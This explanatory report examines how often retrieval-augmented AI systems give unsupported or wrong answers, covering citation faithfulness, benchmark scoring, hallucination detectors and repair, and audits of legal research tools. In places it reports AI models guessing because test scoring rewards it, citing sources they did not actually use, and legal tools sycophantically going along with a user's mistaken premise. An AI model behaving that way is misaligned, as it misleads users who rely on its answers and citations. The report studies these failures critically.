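A bare phrase at the end of a text supports nothing, so a model that used its sources properly should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

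This result is good evidence that matching words can be enough to attract a citation, but Wallat and colleagues' description of it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations seems too strong. The figure measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, and nobody knows how often ordinary citations arise in the same way. The test also doesn't establish that the original answer came from training. As the researchers acknowledge, inserting text could itself change how the model arrives at its answer, and they studied only one model.

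An unfaithful citation to a supporting passage works as well as a faithful one for a reader who only wants to verify one claim, but the difference appears when the documents change. If the assistant's "16 weeks" comes from the policy, editing the policy to say 18 weeks should change the answer. If the figure comes from training, the assistant may keep answering 16 and link to a page that still contains that number.

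### Why guessing pays

Declining to answer would prevent many of these errors, and in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why models decline too rarely. They first argue that a model learns to produce plausible text during initial training, and that statistical pressure leads it to produce some false statements where it can't distinguish them from facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a minimum rate for such errors in models that predict text well, even under ideal conditions. These results concern recall from training, so a document that contains the answer can remove much of the difficulty.

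The other part concerns tests, and it applies to RAG as well. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which beats declining however small p is. Developers who tune models to do well on these tests end up with models that guess, much like students in an exam without negative marking. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, a guess earns

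p − c(1 − p)

and beats declining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays above 50%. With a penalty of three points, it pays above 75%.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want the popular tests to change their scoring. They expect additional hallucination tests to help little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Better scoring would remove that incentive, but the training experiments above suggest that it wouldn't by itself teach a model to recognise when a passage doesn't contain enough information to support an answer.

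AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, reports a separate hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second for correct answers in November 2026 but had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. In October the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' results page, *All evaluations*, also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort. It lists a small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%, so a model evidently doesn't need to know much to decline often.

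The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one, so it can differ widely from the share of all responses that are wrong. In an invented example, one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 60% of the rest, so 12% of its responses are wrong. Another answers 50% correctly and gives wrong answers to 20% of the rest, so 10% of its responses are wrong. The first model's hallucination rate is three times the second's, but their shares of wrong responses are close. The test's net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals, would favour the first model because it answers many more questions correctly.

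AA-Omniscience measures recall without documents, so its rates can't be assumed to apply to RAG. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of that drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But both models gave wrong answers to more than a third of the hand-labelled questions whose documents lacked enough information to answer them.

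## How are these errors measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

An error rate depends on what the tester counts as an error, so the same answer can get very different scores. Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant how parental leave works. The company's documents contain four relevant passages, and the retriever returns three of them in its top five results. The made-up example answer below has three sentences and makes five claims.

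| Sentence | Cited passage | What the passage supports |
|---|---|---|
| You get 16 weeks of paid leave after one year of service. | Leave policy | Both claims |
| You must apply in writing, eight weeks in advance. | Application rules | Only "in writing", because the passage gives no deadline |
| Your pension contributions continue during the leave. | None | Nothing, because no retrieved passage mentions pensions |

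### Several scores for one answer

Recall at k measures the retriever:

recall at 5 = relevant passages in the top 5 / all relevant passages = 3/4 = 75%

To calculate recall, the share of relevant passages that a system retrieves, assessors need to know which passages are relevant. They can't read everything in a large collection, so they usually judge only passages that at least one of the tested systems returned. A relevant passage that every system missed is left out of the calculation, which makes recall look higher than it is.

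The share of supported claims measures the generator:

supported claims / all claims = 3/5 = 60%

This figure depends on how the tester divides the text. If the tester scored whole sentences, only one in three would be fully supported.

Two further measures cover the citations. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives their formulas and describes the track, a yearly comparison of search systems backed by the US standards institute NIST. Each cited sentence gets 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

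citation precision = points / number of citations = (1 + 0.5)/2 = 75%

citation recall = points / number of sentences = (1 + 0.5)/3 = 50%

The uncited pension sentence lowers recall but not precision, so a system could reach perfect precision by citing a source only for its safest sentence. ALCE, an earlier citation benchmark, measures recall by checking whether all of a sentence's citations together support it. For precision, it penalises a citation that does not support the sentence alone and can be removed without weakening the support from the others.

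The strictest measure is the share of answers with no unsupported claim. The example fails, although three of its five claims are supported. Long answers do worse because they contain more claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the share of answers with no unsupported claim is 0.98^n for answers with n claims. That is 90% for five claims, 67% for twenty and 36% for fifty. In practice errors probably cluster, since one misread passage can make several claims unsupported, so the share would fall more slowly as answers get longer.

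RAGChecker, an evaluation tool, identifies which part of a system failed by splitting a reference answer into claims and checking whether each one appears in the retrieved passages. If a claim is missing from the passages, the retriever failed; if the passages contain it but the system's answer omits it, the generator failed.

Measures of support ignore correctness, so "12 weeks" with a citation to the old leave policy would get full marks.

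### What the main benchmarks have found

Human labels are the usual standard for checking automatic scores. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers that six models from 2023 wrote from supplied texts. Two people independently marked the unsupported words in each answer, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of the marked passages, so even people had trouble locating errors exactly. In one answer, a model wrote that the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, but the source gave that range for good pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones.

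Annotators for *RAGTruth* found unsupported material in 43.1% of the answers. They counted a statement as an error if the source didn't support it, even if it was true. Error rates varied by task. GPT-4 made errors in 48 of 989 answers to everyday questions but in 290 of 1,033 descriptions of businesses, which it wrote from structured data and reviews. Some of the errors in those descriptions came from reading an empty data field as "no". Longer answers generally contained more errors, and in question answering and news summaries the errors tended to come near the end. The models tested are old, so *RAGTruth* is now more useful for testing error detectors than for estimating current error rates.

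A system can improve its support score by writing very little. In the TREC comparison, systems wrote answers of up to 400 words to broad questions, such as how sport affects society. Human assessors checked whether each answer contained the essential facts and covered the main subtopics, and whether its citations supported it.

| System | Essential facts included | Subtopics covered | Citation recall |
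|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 6% | 16% | 84% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 19% | 40% | 79% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 37% | 65% | 37% |
| Kun-Third | 39% | 70% | 36% |

The system with the best-supported answers left out almost all the important information, while the system with the most complete answers had weak citations. The first two systems were given a list of passages, but the other two searched for their own. The citation scores come from only 17 questions, and assessors checked only the first citation in each sentence, so they didn't count evidence in later citations.

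In the same comparison, no system found more than 24% of the relevant passages in its top 100 results. Such low recall is sometimes harmless, because a broad question may have several hundred relevant passages that largely repeat each other. For the leave question, however, missing one passage out of four could mean missing the one-year condition.

Upadhyay and colleagues also used a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, to check the citations. It ranked the systems much as the human assessors did, but it gave a higher score to every system that both had graded. Kun-Third's citation recall was 36% according to the human assessors and 50% according to the judge. For another system, hltcoe-gpt5.searcher, the figures were 41% and 68%. A judge like this can help a developer choose between two systems, but a customer who relied on it would underestimate the error rate.

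FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests whether a model sticks to a document of up to 32,000 tokens. It uses the strict measure, so one ungrounded claim fails the whole answer. To stop models from gaining points with vague answers, the judges also fail any answer that doesn't properly address the request. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3" fails if the user asked why revenue fell. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. All these models now have successors.

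Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, produce these scores. The researchers compared them with human raters on 320 answers. Converted to counts, the published percentages show that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 answers that people had rejected and failed 42 of the 252 that people had accepted. GPT-5 passed 22 of the 68 and failed 69 of the 252. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with people more often than either model did, but it would have found no errors.

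Such mistakes make good and bad systems look more alike. If Gemini 2.5 Flash graded alone and always made errors at these rates, a system with 90% clean answers would score

0.90 × 210/252 + 0.10 × 35/68 ≈ 80%

and a system with 60% clean answers would score about 71%. A real gap of 30 points would shrink to less than 10. The margins of about two to three points that the researchers give for their scores cover the luck of the draw in choosing questions, but not this kind of error.

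Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, reports much lower error rates on its leaderboard. Models summarise short articles, and Vectara's own detector compares each summary with its article. By May 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). *HalluLens* (2025) lists error rates from December 2024 of 1.5% for GPT-4o, 3.9% for Llama-3.1-405B and 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are compatible with the FACTS results because the task is easier and the grader is different. They also exclude the search errors a whole RAG system can make, because the model is always given the right article.

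Abstention affects rankings here too. In another FACTS test, which checked correctness and let models search the web, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Opus 73.2%. But Claude declined to answer 16.9% of the questions and Gemini 4.4%, so Claude gave slightly fewer wrong answers, 9.9% compared with 11.8%.

### How detectors work

Benchmarks measure average performance, whereas a detector tries to identify the bad answers one by one. Detectors mostly use one of three methods.

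A similarity detector turns the answer and the passages into vectors, as a retriever does, and flags an answer whose vector is far from that of every passage. It takes little compute, but it can miss a wrong number because "You get 12 weeks" and "You get 16 weeks" have similar vectors. An entailment detector uses a model trained on pairs of texts to estimate the probability that a passage implies a sentence from the answer. A judge model is prompted with the passages and the answer to assess whether the answer is faithful to the passages.

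In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector that combined whole-text similarity, single-word similarity and entailment. He used known bad answers to set its threshold so that it would catch about 95% of similar ones, and counted how many sound answers it flagged.

| Test set | Where the bad answers came from | Bad answers caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
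| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| *RAGTruth* | Six models from 2023 | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The detector looked perfect on the artificial errors because a swapped answer is about something else and is therefore far from the document. On HaluEval, sound and bad answers had almost the same average score, so a threshold low enough to flag the bad answers also flagged the sound ones. A vendor that tests its detector only on swapped answers could truthfully report excellent results for a product that flags nearly every answer in actual use.

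On HaluEval, a GPT-4o-mini judge caught 67% of the bad answers and falsely flagged 7% of the sound ones. The similarity-based detector caught more errors, but even when its threshold was relaxed to catch about 67%, it still flagged roughly 78% of the sound answers.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The 88% comes from 65 sound answers, so the true figure could be from 77% to 95%. The judge graded only 200 examples, and its false-flag rate is listed in the appendix as 11% instead of 7%. Sinha treats the HaluEval errors as natural, but Niu and colleagues describe HaluEval as a mix of synthetic and natural answers. The study also covers only answers from old models.

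Sinha concludes that only reasoning-based methods work. That seems too strong, since an ensemble of entailment models in the same study cut false flags on HaluEval to 57%, and later tests of specialised checkers had better results. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, compared several detectors on the same sentences. The scores below are again AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

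| Detector | *RAGTruth* | Meeting summaries | Short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Probability with and without the documents | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Judge model with 14 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The second method measures how much less likely a sentence becomes when the documents are removed from the prompt. The drop should be large for a sentence that depends on the documents and small for one that comes from the model's training. The method fails when the model learned the answer in training, which may be why it did worst on short factual questions. MiniCheck came close to the judge on *RAGTruth* with about one twenty-eighth of the computation, so it is a reasonable alternative for a company that can't afford to run a judge on every sentence.

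A detector with an AUC of 0.83 may have to flag a large share of good sentences to catch 95% of the bad ones. None of the detectors came close to perfect, and all did worse on short factual answers, the kind many users want from a company assistant.

A more recent method checks names, numbers and other noun phrases separately. It finds the best evidence for each one, compares wording, meaning and figures, and tests whether the match holds after small changes to the evidence. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.88 for this method on answers from Llama-2-13B. The method suits errors such as "12 weeks" instead of "16 weeks". It could still miss an answer that combines the British and German leave policies, because every name and number in that answer appears in the evidence.

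### What gets past a detector

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported and that a judge performs as GPT-4o-mini did on HaluEval. It flags 67 of the 100 bad answers and 63 of the 900 good ones. The other 870 answers pass, and 33 of them are bad:

33 / 870 = 3.8%

The judge lowers the error rate among the answers users see from 10% to 3.8%, but nearly half of the answers it flags are good. If its false-flag rate is really 11%, it flags 99 good answers and the remaining error rate is 4.0%. False flags therefore hardly affect the remaining risk, but they make the system less useful.

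As the system improves, a larger share of the judge's flags are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were bad, the same judge would flag about seven of them along with 69 good ones. A reviewer who finds about ten good answers for every bad one among those flagged may stop reading carefully.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, provide a similar count from labelled data. They trained a Llama-2-13B detector on part of *RAGTruth* and ran it on 2,700 other answers, 943 of which people had marked as containing errors. The detector flagged 916 answers, 740 of them correctly. Of the 1,784 answers it did not flag, 203 (11.4%) contained errors, compared with 34.9% of all 2,700. These figures come from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable results.

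### Repairing the answers

After a detector flags an answer, the software can withhold it, send it to a person or try to repair it. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested three kinds of repair on the 916 flagged answers. Their software split the answers into 7,926 claims, and a Qwen model estimated whether the source supported each one. The software then deleted the doubtful claims, replaced them with text from the source or had a smaller model rewrite them. It rejected replacements and rewrites that failed a second check.

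One claim read, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source mentioned only the 15 years. Deleting the claim removed both facts, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement sometimes gave poor results, such as replacing a claim that a restaurant's ambience was classy with a sentence saying that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming".

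Three judge models then checked the original and repaired answers for unsupported content. The table shows the drop, after repair, in the share of answers where they found any.

| Judge model | After deletion | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.2 points | 28.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1 points | 20.9 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.3 points | 1.5 points |

Deletion removed more unsupported content than rewriting but kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1%. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, so the trade-off is probably real. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the judges were poor at recognising sound answers. Qwen accepted 25.6% of the answers that people had marked as clean, and Gemma accepted only 2.3%. Qwen still flagged unsupported content in 65.2% of the rewritten answers, but some of those flags were probably false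 alarms.

The repair software also edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the detector had wrongly flagged. The model that checked single claims caused much of this. Of the 2,584 claims it marked as doubtful that the researchers could match to human labels, people had found nothing wrong with 1,549. A system could do very well on this kind of test by deleting most of what it writes, and nobody tested whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

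Choosing a different answer may work better than editing a bad one, and the evidence comes from human labels. Niu and colleagues took one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4 for each of 450 tasks. Picking one at random gave an error rate of 9.8%, and picking one in which their detector found nothing wrong gave 4.8%. With two weaker models the rate fell from 52.4% to 19.3%, but the detector flagged both answers for 122 of the 450 tasks, so the system would have had to decline those tasks or generate more answers.

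### What a sample of checked answers can establish

Suppose a company checks 300 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If a check of 300 answers finds no errors, a true error rate of up to about 1% is still possible at 95% confidence. For a system that answers 100,000 questions a year, a 1% error rate means 1,000 bad answers a year. When no errors are found, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of answers checked, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

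This calculation assumes that the checker catches every error and that the answers are independent. If a checker that catches only 67% of errors finds none in 300 answers, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.5%. If the 300 questions concern only ten policies, one outdated policy can make 30 answers wrong, so the sample contains less information than 300 independent answers would.

Benchmark questions must also resemble those that users ask, but often they don't. Niu and colleagues kept only everyday questions, with three passages for each. Cheng and colleagues left out FACTS Grounding tasks that required expert knowledge or mathematics, and for their search test they removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. *FaithBench* (2024) reports that some items in Vectara's original test set were written to trick models. Such choices can make the measured error rate lower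 or higher than the rate a particular user would see.

For example, suppose an assistant gets 5% of routine questions wrong and 30% of unusual ones. A test with equal numbers of both gives an error rate of 17.5%. If 95% of employees' questions are routine, the rate in use is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 6.25%

The lower figure is right for the company as a whole, but it doesn't help an employee with an unusual question. A company can estimate both rates by sampling questions from its logs and checking extra examples of rare question types.

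Finally, the product may change after the test, and a newer model isn't always better at this task. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. The documents, search settings and prompt can also change. Scores from different years may not be comparable, because the graders change too. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports an early top score of 83.6% on FACTS Grounding for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but that score came from an older set of judges. A company can detect these changes by rerunning a fixed set of questions after each update and having people check some of the grades. It should hide some of the questions from its developers, because a system tuned on the test questions can improve on them without improving on anything else.

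## How often are AI legal research tools wrong?

Legal research companies made some of the strongest promises about RAG. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its chatbot, Lexis+ AI. Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts" because it answered only from reliable databases. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database and bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. One of its executives said in February 2024 that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, who collected these statements, found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for them.

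The companies also used the word "hallucination" differently. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant plausible answers that are completely false. The LexisNexis promise covers only linked citations, so even a completely wrong answer can satisfy it. For example, a tool could keep the promise by citing the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. LexisNexis may have sometimes broken even this narrow promise, because McGreel reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025, though the promise didn't cover those citations if they had no links.

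### Real cases, wrong answers

Lexis+ AI offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke* (2010), as a notable opinion by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words, so its vector probably lay close to the question's. The generator then answered as if Wilgarten were real. It also mentioned an appeal against a decision by Judge Ellis, which hardly fits an opinion by Wilgarten. The real author was a third judge, Leonie Brinkema. The opinion wasn't notable either, since it was unpublished and only one later decision cites it outside the case's own history.

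Lexis+ AI made a different kind of error in its abortion answer. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which has been overruled, and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which LexisNexis's own status symbol marked as positive. Courts now apply rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to satisfy. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, gave the same outdated test but cited three articles that all discuss the end of *Casey*, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. A better search might have prevented Lexis+ AI's error, but Ask Practical Law AI had already found articles with the right information.

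The researchers asked Lexis+ AI the abortion question in a trial run before registering their test, and left its answer out of the results.

### The 2024 test

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before the test began. This prevented them from later picking the questions that made the tools look worst.

| Group | Questions | Example |
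|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

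The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand because LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024 and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

The researchers called an answer accurate if it was correct and its main claims had valid citations, and hallucinated if it contained anything false or was misgrounded. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A partial answer could count as correct if everything in it was true.

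One of three graders with legal expertise marked each answer. A fourth grader, who hadn't seen their marks, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 41 of them. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this level of agreement substantial, but graders can still disagree about roughly one answer in seven.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
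|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% |

With 202 questions, the margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI's 17% and slightly wider for Westlaw's 33%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column, largely because it gave so few complete answers. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often had nothing to cite. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 over the whole test, but direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than those from GPT-4, which had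 no legal database.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, at 350 words on average compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for a mistake. If both tools had made errors independently and at the same rate per word, the 21% for Lexis+ AI would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length:

1 − 0.79^(350/219) ≈ 0.31

The actual figure for Westlaw was 44%, so length can explain a little less than half of the difference.

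The tools were most accurate on trick questions with a false premise, so those questions don't explain the poor results. This was partly because the graders accepted a reply that no relevant sources existed. Lexis+ AI corrected the false premise of one question, about the time limit for a type of fraud claim, and cited the amended statute. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about a particular place or time, but they were also frequent on general research, the main use vendors advertise for these tools.

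### Why the tools failed

The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, though not the exact passages the language model received. Magesh and colleagues compared those documents with the answers to suggest causes for each hallucination. A hallucination could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
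| Naive retrieval (the search missed the most relevant sources) | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority (the source was overruled or didn't apply) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy (the tool went along with the user's mistake) | 6% | 0% | 3% |

When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. Other searches failed because the tool didn't identify the legal issue. For a bar exam question on whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, though the real issue was negligence.

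Lexis+ AI, for example, used an inapplicable case about tax court deadlines to answer a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule.

Westlaw's tool more often retrieved useful sources but misstated their content. It credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the game's developer. It gave the opposite of the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Robers v. United States*. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which a state court can't do on a question of federal law.

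These causes need different fixes. Better search could have helped with many of Lexis+ AI's errors but far fewer of Westlaw's. But the Lexis+ AI percentages are based on only about 34 hallucinated answers, so its two leading causes differ by about three answers. Reasoning errors lead more clearly at Westlaw, with roughly 41 of 67 hallucinated answers compared with 15 for the next cause. Some of these reasoning errors may still have been partly search errors, since the software could have found the right case but passed the wrong excerpt to the model.

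### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, the company's main tool for researching case law. The researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. They also point out that the company marketed Practical Law for general legal research. Thomson Reuters gave them access after the first results came out. The Westlaw tool answered more questions accurately than Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

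The other complaint was that the questions weren't typical of what lawyers ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use. They chose hard questions because lawyers need research most when the law is disputed or changing, and only the vendors know what their customers ask. Those questions may also change as lawyers learn what the tools do well.

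How much this objection matters depends on what the vendor promised. A few counterexamples refute a claim that a tool never makes up facts, however unusual the questions. "Nearly zero" is a claim about frequency, so it could in principle be true for everyday questions even if the tool failed a third of the hard ones. But hallucinations were common in all four groups of questions, so this is likely only if everyday questions are much easier than the 80 general ones. Thomson Reuters could have settled the point by publishing error rates on a sample of real questions.

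After the test, LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI and changed its wording to "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The company was more candid about wrong answers but still used "hallucination-free" in the same narrow sense.

### What newer tests measure

The 2024 figures are now out of date. *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* (James, 2026) describes AI companies releasing legal research tools after courts fined lawyers for citing fake cases. The most relevant later test is in *VLAIR*, an October 2025 legal research report by Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems. Six law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, helped Vals AI write 200 questions with reference answers, though the company later discarded one question. In July 2025, Vals AI gave the questions to three legal tools (Alexi,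 Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers who could use anything except generative AI.

Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, citation quality 40%, and clarity 10%. Overall, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal tools scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT 80%. Alexi put the lawyers' accuracy at 71% in a press release about the results.

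Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy. They gave two if the conclusion was right but the answer contained minor errors or omissions, and zero if the answer was wrong or missing. An accuracy score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. For example, 100 answers would score 80% if 80 got three points and 20 got none. They would also score 80% if 40 got three points and 60 got two, but then every conclusion would be right. Magesh and colleagues counted any false statement as a hallucination, so under their rules the second set could have a hallucination rate of up to 60%. Comparing the 65% that Lexis+ AI got in 2024 with the 80% here therefore doesn't establish how much legal tools improved.

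The lawyers had the lowest average score but fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' shorter answers often lost points for leaving out details in the model answer. In court, relying on a brief but correct answer may carry less risk than relying on a detailed one with the wrong conclusion. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised these as securities terms and got full marks, while the AI products scored between 3% and 80%, with some treating it as a real estate question.

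Vals AI also reports that the AI products scored higher than the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers led by nine points where they did better. These margins imply an average AI lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the lead in the overall scores is five to nine points. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, so the overall scores are safer to use.

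Every question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law to answer this question". This made the search easier, and Vals AI acknowledges that it may not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score didn't fall.

The bigger limitation is that Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. An industry news report, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, noted that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took the test and then didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vendors with bad scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published results may make the market as a whole look better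 than it is. An earlier Vals report from February 2025 included Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, as LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) recounts, but that report covered tasks such as summarising documents and left out legal research.

Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is also its customer, but it does not disclose who paid for the study. The blind grading partly protects against bias. Magesh and colleagues had no such ties to the vendors, but they had to work without the vendors' cooperation and type in every question. They would like an independent body to test legal AI, as NIST tests face recognition.

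Vendors can also overstate the results of a careful test in their advertising. Alexi states in a press release that ChatGPT's rate of non-response was four times higher than its own, a difference of eight questions to two. It also presents its better citation score as "tangibly reducing compliance and malpractice risk", although the study measured neither risk.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has built several tests of its own. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes a set of research problems on US case law that Harvey made with the data company Snorkel AI. They chose only problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search, which is a sensible way to track progress but can't give a general error rate.

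Harvey later tested how well models write legal briefs, using case law and filings from Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes US court records. Hicks (2026) summarises the findings in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, an article for the nonprofit. Even the strongest models sometimes gave up points the client didn't need to concede, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Harvey has a commercial interest in showing where general models fall short because it sells its own research tool. That tool draws on more than nine million court opinions from the same nonprofit, according to Harvey's *US Case Law*.

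Two other tests cover newer models but not the legal research products built on them. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes an outside run of a Harvey benchmark with 120 private tasks. A model passes a task only if its work meets every item on a checklist, so it fails for missing one clause just as it does for inventing a case. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first of 149 models on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a test of legal reasoning, with 88.56%. Most LegalBench tasks supply the legal text in the prompt, so the score mainly reflects how well a model reasons about that text, whereas a research tool can also fail to find the right text.

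None of these later tests gives an error rate for the current research tools from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Newer models probably misread fewer cases than 2024 models did, but a law firm can't tell from public figures how many errors remain in the product it pays for.

### What a link check and a citator can catch

A lawyer who wants to check an answer has three main options. The quickest is to see whether the cited case exists. Free Law Project runs a free lookup for this, and its version for software developers checks citations against more than 18 million in its database. A lawyer can also use a citator, such as LexisNexis's Shepard's or Westlaw's KeyCite, to see how later courts have treated the case. The slowest option is to read the case.

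Hicks matches each check to the kind of mistake it can catch. A lookup catches fake cases, a citator catches overturned cases, and careful reading catches cases that don't support the point they're cited for. Some errors from the 2024 test are harder to sort because the problem lies in a second case that the cited one discusses.

| Error | Lookup | Citator | Reading the cited case |
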